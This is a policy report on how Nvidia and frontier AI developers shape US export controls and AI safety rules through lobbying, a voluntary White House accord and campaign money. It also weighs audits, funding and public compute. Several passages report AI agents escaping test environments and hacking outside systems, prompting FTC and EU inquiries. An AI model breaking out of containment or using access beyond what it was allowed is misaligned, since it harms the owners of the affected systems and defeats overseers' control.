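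Access to officials may have mattered more than money. Three people with knowledge of Teter's communications told CBS that he spoke several times a day to senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issues export licences. The SIA honoured Lutnick at an event in March. Nvidia has also set up a political action committee, but it can legally give only small donations to each candidate.

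Teter led Nvidia's campaign against the export controls and also its efforts to comply with them. Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had named Teter as the executive with whom "the buck stops" on export compliance, according to *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Congress and the AI Overwatch Act

Nvidia's clearest success came in December 2025. Lawmakers had tried to add the GAIN AI Act to the annual defence bill, but Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that Congress left it out. The act would have made chipmakers offer their most powerful chips to American customers before selling them to China. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025) reported that supporters had argued this would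 ease shortages at home. Microsoft publicly backed the act, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon did too. Hyperscalers that wanted more chips therefore opposed their supplier, but the White House sided with Nvidia.

Senator Jim Banks tried again in 2026 with the AI Overwatch Act and got it into the Senate's defence bill in July (WBIW, 2026, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*). Two related measures also went in, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the provisions (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). A former Republican congressman argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) that the provisions would harm the American AI chip industry.

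This time the opponents appear to have failed. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. As Faisal describes the agreed terms, the AI Overwatch Act would:

- ban sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months
- give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips
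- restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres

Blackwell is one generation newer than the H200, so the ban alone would not stop a president from approving the H200 again, although Congress would have a chance to object. The other two measures are the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The MATCH Act would limit sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Negotiators had already softened it. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the newer one would require ASML to get American permission.

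None of this was law by 5 December. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and the president would have to veto the whole bill to stop these parts.

### Huang's resignation and return

A scandal contributed a good deal to the change in Congress. By 12 November 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, had resigned after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US authorities suspect Alice Huang of spying for China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Jensen Huang does not believe this. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that agreement on limiting chip exports to China was growing.

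Four days later, the Commerce Department published its rule on overseas data centres, which *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described as the first policy response to the scandal. The department also restricted seven Asian companies, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026). But on 23 November Nvidia's board reinstated Huang and said, citing information from the government, that his return posed no risk to national security.

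Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Trump phoned Huang twice during the gap and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Trump has acknowledged supporting the return partly because of worry about a falling stock market.

In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Jensen Huang admitted for the first time that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had broken export laws or knowingly diverted chips, and blamed a long chain of resellers. He said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed and was still investigating. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after it blocked some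 of Nvidia's inspections. Huang also denied giving Alice Huang sensitive information, but admitted that he had not told the board or the government about the relationship.

Senators also asked about money, and Huang said he had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom and attended a $1 million dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home. Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act, and asked why Huang now claimed to support limits like those in the act.

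The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed and has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reports that senior Democrats have opened an investigation of the administration's dealings with Nvidia. In the hearing's opening statements, Scott demanded that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

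### Was it capture?

The record meets part of the standard that Carpenter and Moss set for proving regulatory capture. The 2018 law behind the controls directs the government to restrict exports that would significantly strengthen another country's military, which gives a usable definition of the public interest. Policy moved towards Nvidia's commercial interest when the government allowed exports of the H20 and then the much faster H200. Nvidia clearly wanted this change and worked hard for it.

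The evidence that Nvidia's efforts caused the change is weak. Huang met Trump a few days before the H20 reversal in July 2025, but that timing does not show that the meeting changed the decision. An episode from that April suggests that such timing can be misleading. NPR reported that the administration had dropped a plan to restrict the H20 after Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, probably the one senators asked about. Within days, the government restricted the H20 anyway.

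Nvidia has also lost often. Two administrations restricted its best chips, and if the defence bill passes, Nvidia's victory over the GAIN AI Act will have delayed new limits by only a year. A captured regulator would normally favour the company more consistently. Capture may describe particular decisions, but not the whole period since 2022. The CBS account of officials overruling national security concerns is a reason to look closely at the 2025 licences.

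### The argument for keeping China dependent

Officials may have sincerely believed that selling to China was good strategy. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips write their programs for its CUDA software, which makes it harder for them to switch to Huawei. Huawei also misses out on the experience it would gain from filling those orders itself. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Huang has made the same case for years. The argument may be right even though Nvidia profits from it.

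The argument that selling American chips to China slows Huawei's progress depends on whether Huawei lacks customers or parts. Suppose Chinese companies want 100 units of compute and Huawei can make at most 20. If Nvidia sells them 50, China has 70 units, and Huawei still sells all 20 and learns as much as before. If Huawei could make 100, Nvidia's sales would cut its output in half and slow its learning. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the first case is more realistic, because a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many chips Huawei can make. American sales would then mostly add to China's compute in the short run, and only the argument that they keep Chinese developers using Nvidia's software would still apply.

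The government's decisions also fit the strategy of keeping Chinese customers loyal less well over time. Selling them a fourth-best chip is a coherent way to do that, but the H200 was only one generation behind the best. Chinese officials can also defeat the strategy on their own by telling companies not to buy American chips. The dissent inside the White House in 2025 shows that people without Nvidia's financial interest were divided, which is some evidence of a real policy debate but does not explain why one side won.

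### A government that used its control over Nvidia

Government bargaining explains the policy reversals better than capture does. Officials restricted H20 exports in April 2025, when the trade conflict with China was at its worst, and allowed them again in July. Lutnick said the July decision was part of an agreement over Chinese rare-earth magnets. The government then charged for permission to export, first 15% and later 25%. These deals resemble the payments in the model by Callander and colleagues, except that the money went to the Treasury. That August, the government demanded that Intel's chief executive resign and then received shares in the company, which also looks more like government pressure on a chipmaker than a chipmaker's influence over the government.

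This supports Ducci and Miller's warning that politicians can capture large firms more easily than small ones. Trump needed to deal with only one chief executive to affect most of the world's AI chips. The company may have given the $25 million for the ballroom to win favours or because it feared what would happen if it refused.

In November 2026, Trump helped to restore Nvidia's chief executive, who was under investigation by Congress, partly to protect the stock market. Nvidia did not need to lobby for this, because its share price affects the savings of millions of voters. Authorities have hesitated to punish large banks for similar reasons. The evidence fits mutual dependence between Nvidia and the government better than control by either.

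Licensing officials could most easily have shown which motives mattered. If the inquiries obtain their advice on the H20 and H200, it should become clearer whether specialists supported the sales, or whether their superiors overruled them and why. Without those records, any confident answer would rest mostly on timing.

Nvidia has more reason to fight export limits than domestic rules on AI developers. Export limits make it lose customers, while having to report which American data centres hold its chips would mean some paperwork. It also gave way quickly under pressure, expanding its compliance programmes on 30 November, days before Huang testified (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). According to Faisal, companies outside the United States that rent out Nvidia chips will have to install software that can track the chips for US government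 audits. A government would probably find it easier to make Nvidia count its chips than to make it stop selling them.

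## How frontier AI developers shape the rules that apply to them

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an agreement on AI safety at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) names the six leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The first five companies were the largest American frontier developers, and Nvidia had designed roughly two thirds of the world's AI compute.

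The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI, sets out four layers of control for companies that train frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
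- an independent outside auditor that also assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the other three layers

The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The accord is voluntary and leaves open whether Congress should later write its terms into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

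These layers resemble the way large American companies audit their accounts. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made listed companies put an independent board committee in charge of the outside auditor. But the accord has no equivalent of the public body that the same law created to inspect auditors, or of the prison terms that executives can face for knowingly certifying false accounts.

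### Who wrote the accord

Zuckerberg drafted the accord, according to Semafor and Politico reports summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg discussed it with Huang and sent a draft to the other guests before the lunch, and Huang helped win their support. Two people familiar with the meeting said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Microsoft and Amazon sent representatives to the lunch but did not sign.

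The accord supports both the view that concentration makes developers easier to oversee and the view that it makes them harder to oversee. The companies that mattered most were few enough to agree on a text in about a week, which thirty developers could hardly have done. But one of those companies wrote the first draft, and the accord has no penalties or timetable.

It is hard to say whether this was regulatory capture. The industry's part is unusually well documented, but Trump had already resisted new safety rules, so without the accord there might have been no commitments at all. However, two weeks before the lunch, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. A voluntary agreement gives other lawmakers a reason to wait. *Trump's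 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called the accord only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

### What voluntary promises have achieved before

AI companies made similar promises to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these promises. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies may do more than they disclose, particularly on security, so these scores probably understate what some of them did.

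The chemical industry has a longer record of self-regulation. After the Bhopal disaster in India, American manufacturers set up a voluntary programme called Responsible Care. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. They blamed the lack of penalties for members that ignored the programme's code.

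Self-regulation worked better in the American nuclear industry. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the utilities founded an institute whose engineers inspect every nuclear plant. Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, argues that the institute improved safety because a serious accident at one plant could shut down all of them. The small number of utilities helped, since their chief executives met and compared ratings. But the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed it in 1987.

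AI developers share some of this risk, because a disaster caused by one company's model would bring strict rules for all of them. But an AI developer that delays a model for safety tests may lose business to a rival, whereas utilities in the 1980s seldom competed for customers. The accord also lacks a public regulator that can shut down a company's model when the other signatories' criticism fails.

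### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and the public. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office (Yildirim, 2026, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*). The Force has no legal authority or budget of its own (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

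The Force's own job is only to coordinate, but some of its leaders have power through their other jobs. Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, after AI agents escaped from their testing environments. Ferguson can compel both companies to hand over documents, and he was in the room when they signed the accord.

Before he joined the government, Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes an interview in which he argued that rigid legislation would quickly become obsolete and have unintended consequences. That concern is reasonable because compute thresholds can become outdated within a few years, and some people without a stake in the industry share it. His background is a reason to check the argument, but does not show that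 it is wrong.

Kupor and other officials also believe that securities law will give force to audits and reports to boards. If an auditor tells a board that a safety control has failed and the company tells investors that the control works, shareholders can sue. This gives companies a reason to be honest, but the law protects investors, not the public. A company that warns its investors of a danger has largely met its duty to them, even if it does nothing about it. In its leaked share prospectus, Anthropic already warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

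The Force's 120 days would end around the beginning of February 2027. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have such a body, which writes and enforces many of their rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair, supervises it and can reject its rules. An AI equivalent without a supervisor would be closer to the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

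Regular meetings between the developers could also make it harder for a regulator to judge one developer by comparing it with the others. If all five agree beforehand on what to measure, the regulator may never learn what they left out.

### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Members of Congress have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills in the current session.

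The trend in lobbying spending is more certain than the amounts. Project On Government Oversight's figures imply that Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI together spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. But *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) gives figures that total $4.4 million: $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI. The two counts may treat payments to outside lobbying firms differently. Meta alone spent $5.99 million in that quarter.

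These sums are small for the companies. The $7.5 million is less than Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in two hours. Cost is therefore unlikely to limit their lobbying.

The sums going into campaigns are much larger, because American law allows unlimited donations to super PACs, political committees that run their own advertising and may not coordinate it with a candidate. Leading the Future, a super PAC founded in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million that year. It favours a single national framework over state laws. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. By February 2026 Meta had put $65 million into its own committees, mainly for state elections.

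Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety rules, but the side that wanted lighter rules had far more money. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, overstated the imbalance when he told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money" opposed regulation.

Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee aligned with Trump (Reuters, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). Brockman signed the accord for OpenAI the following year. The donation may have helped him gain access to Trump, but a president who wanted an agreement with the largest developers would have invited OpenAI anyway.

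### What AI policy experts say about influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry influences American policy. Fifteen experts mentioned agenda-setting, 13 mentioned advocacy (including lobbying), and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. Nine mentioned companies' control over information. The industry's social status and its influence over the media each came up in seven interviews.

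The experts interviewed worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasize some goals at the expense of others. They were less concerned that industry would lobby for strict rules that keep out competitors. The interviews show what well-informed people believed in 2024, not how much each channel of influence changed policy, and many experts may mention a channel because it is easier to see.

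Later events fit the experts' emphasis on agenda-setting. Zuckerberg's draft determined what the leaders discussed at the lunch, and it cost Meta almost nothing compared with its lobbying budget. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) criticise the Senate for a similar reason in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, conducted much of the Senate's work on AI in private meetings that several technology chief executives attended, so outsiders could not challenge what senators heard.

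Companies also control much of the information about their own mistakes. Regulators learned from the developers themselves of several cases in which AI agents broke into outside systems. On the day of the accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee might have heard those warnings if staff could have reached it without going through the executives.

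Critics of regulation accuse the developers of a different kind of capture. In October 2025 Sacks said Anthropic was exaggerating the dangers of AI to obtain rules that would hurt smaller companies. Strict rules can hurt smaller companies, but California's law, which Anthropic endorsed, does little to keep out start-ups because it includes a revenue test.

### Whether the developers act as one

All five developers signed the accord, but they have often disagreed about binding rules. The table compares their responses to two earlier proposals. California's SB 1047 would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The EU's code of practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act.

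| Developer | California's SB 1047 (2024) | EU code of practice (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | Signed |
| Meta | Opposed | Refused to sign |
| Anthropic | Cautiously favourable after amendments | Signed |
| xAI | Musk supported it | Signed only the safety chapter |

Only OpenAI and Google took the same position both times. The companies' interests explain some of these positions. Meta published its models' weights at the time, and SB 1047 could have made the company liable for what other people did with them. Musk's support is harder to explain this way, since xAI would have had to follow the law too.

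The developers have also disagreed about liability. In 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from lawsuits over some very large disasters if they published safety reports and did not act recklessly. Anthropic opposed it. All developers would benefit from lower liability, so lobbying theory predicts that they would lobby on the same side. Anthropic may have valued its reputation for safety more than the protection, or it may have opposed the bill on principle.

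The disagreements give a regulator useful information. When Anthropic says it can accept a transparency rule, other developers find it harder to argue that nobody could. But the accord shows that the five can agree on terms that require little of each of them.

### Bills in Congress

Companies' positions on federal bills are harder to compare. Lobbying reports list the bills a company worked on, but not whether it supported them.

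In March 2025 OpenAI and Google asked the Trump administration for federal rules that would override state AI laws. A few months later, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a proposal to freeze state laws for ten years and argued that Congress should first require developers to be open about their safety testing. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

The Great American AI Act of June 2026, proposed by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, combined parts of what each side wanted. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, a shorter period than the one Amodei had opposed. In return, four developers would face audits, including xAI but not Meta, although Meta had more compute at the end of 2025.

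Tech Times reported that labour unions and consumer advocates objected to the draft, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Obernolte and Scott Franklin, another Republican, introduced a second bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with Trahan as a co-sponsor. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers, and set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Franklin said it covered only a "handful of companies", so its sponsors treated concentration as an advantage.

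In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, called for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing AI models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The act had not become law by early December. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

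Frontier AI developers will be shaping the rules in a different Congress, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for the leadership, wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies. Senator John Hickenlooper asked both candidates for a plan and proposed a select committee on AI in a letter published by his office (2026). He also suggested that the Senate consider banning AI systems from improving themselves without human control.

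This competition between candidates bears on the argument that the public is too scattered to resist a few large firms. That argument assumes that most voters pay no attention. Hickok and Rotenberg report that more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies usually get their way on issues voters ignore but lose much of this advantage when voters start to care.

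However, public attention may not last until officials write the detailed rules. Few voters will follow a dispute over what an auditor may inspect, but the developers' lobbyists will. Trump can also veto a bill, and Democrats alone do not have the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

### Regulating other countries' developers

The European Union is a partial test of whether regulators are stricter with foreign firms, because none of the five largest developers in Epoch AI's data is European. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €30 billion in revenue could be fined up to €900 million.

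The Commission plans to use these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, because both companies had disclosed that their AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

Some lawyers think the cases may fail, because the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. The Commission could respond that developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The exemption would be harder to claim if a company was testing a version of a model it already sold. Courts have not yet settled what the exemption covers.

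The FTC is investigating the same companies, so the wish to protect leading domestic companies did not stop American officials from acting. The Commission and the FTC differ more in their legal powers than in their willingness to act. The Commission can enforce duties that lawmakers wrote for AI models, while the FTC usually has to show that a company deceived or unfairly harmed consumers.

Europe also has a developer to protect, the much smaller French company Mistral. In 2023 Mistral lobbied against binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who held shares in it. Concern for the company divided governments that had supported the law, and France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules with self-regulation. The final law kept binding duties but applied the heaviest ones only to models with systemic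 risk.

Foreign regulators can also come under pressure from the developers' own government. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. The European Commission cannot respond by cutting off the developers' chips. Its main power is to close a market of about 450 million people, which would also deprive European businesses of the best models.

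### The government as customer

Governments also buy from the companies they oversee. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A few weeks later, civilian agencies could get a year of access to ChatGPT and Claude for $1 per agency. The $1 price suggests that the companies wanted something other than immediate revenue, probably future contracts and officials who were familiar with their products.

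On the morning of the accord, Trump launched America.gov, a website that uses AI to help people find government services. The Straits Times reported that the launch programme listed Google, SpaceX and Meta as sponsors. An agency whose staff and services depend on a model will find it harder to support an order suspending that model.

The government can also use its purchases against a developer. In early 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow the military to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would keep Claude out of military contracts. The Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, even though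 the supply-chain label would treat Anthropic as a danger to the military.

On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to replace them. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The next day the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and the military's Maven targeting system reportedly still ran on Claude. The Pentagon could find another supplier quickly because there were several developers, but it could not as quickly replace a model already built into its systems.

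Hardware concentration could have made the dispute much worse for Anthropic. Hegseth announced that companies that did business with the military could not have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon and Google supply most of Anthropic's compute and are also military contractors. If they had obeyed the announcement literally, Anthropic would have lost the means to train and run its models. The formal order covered only the use of Claude in military contracts, so both companies continued to serve Anthropic.

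Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company illegally for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the case.

The dispute is strong evidence that a government can put pressure on a frontier developer through its customers and suppliers. But the Pentagon used this power to make a developer loosen its own safety limits. Its officials made a serious argument that elected leaders and the law, not a private company, should decide how the military uses its tools. Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force.

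### Independent auditors

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, independent funding and better access for civil society groups. Several AI oversight proposals would put these ideas into practice, starting with outside audits. The main proposals in Washington all include some form of outside evaluation but differ over who chooses and pays the auditor.

Who chooses and pays an auditor can matter a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when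 it was above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and their factories reduced their pollution.

When developers choose their own auditors, concentration gives auditors more reason to avoid offending them. With five developers, an auditor that offends one loses about a fifth of its possible customers. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally would remove most of that pressure.

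Auditing a model is harder than measuring pollution because an inspector can repeat a reading, but no agreed test shows that a model is safe. Few organisations can evaluate frontier models, and those few depend on developers for access. The FTC's investigation of METR shows that the government can target evaluators. Auditors would also need strict security rules to protect what they learn.

### Secure funding

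A regulator with its own income cannot lose its budget for angering a company with allies in Congress, as the supervisor of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac nearly did. Developers could fund the regulator through a fee fixed by law. A fee totaling $100 million a year across the five largest American developers, divided in proportion to their compute, would cost OpenAI about $28 million and SpaceXAI about $10 million. Anthropic spends more than that each day on compute and infrastructure.

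The levy would make the regulator depend on a few payers. If OpenAI failed or moved abroad, 28% of the budget would disappear unless the others paid more. Companies can also use fees to bargain with their regulator. Drug companies pay for much of the US Food and Drug Administration's work reviewing medicines, and every five years the agency negotiates with them over the fees and how quickly it must work. A fixed amount in the law would avoid such negotiations, but it might soon be too small for an industry whose spending doubles or triples each year.

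Independent funding also gives less protection than its supporters hope. Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve instead of annual budgets. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024, but in 2025 Congress cut the bureau's funding cap almost in half and the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of its staff. Some critics consider independent funding undemocratic because it weakens lawmakers' control over officials who make mistakes.

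### Public compute

A government could also own enough chips to test models itself. Britain has built a public supercomputer with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips, and California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public cluster. At $2 per chip-hour, 10,000 H100s would cost about $175 million a year. Those chips would need more than nine months for one training run of 10^26 operations, so a government with that many chips could not compete with frontier developers. But testing finished models takes far less compute, and university researchers could work on safety without asking a company for chips.

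Buying the chips would send more money to Nvidia. Accepting them as gifts would be worse for independence. The American government's pilot programme for shared research computing has relied partly on contributions from Nvidia and Microsoft.

A public cluster would not give a regulator access to closed models, because developers keep the weights secret. It would therefore help most with downloadable models, which a regulator can already test without anyone's permission. To test Claude or GPT independently, the regulator would need a law requiring developers to provide access before release.
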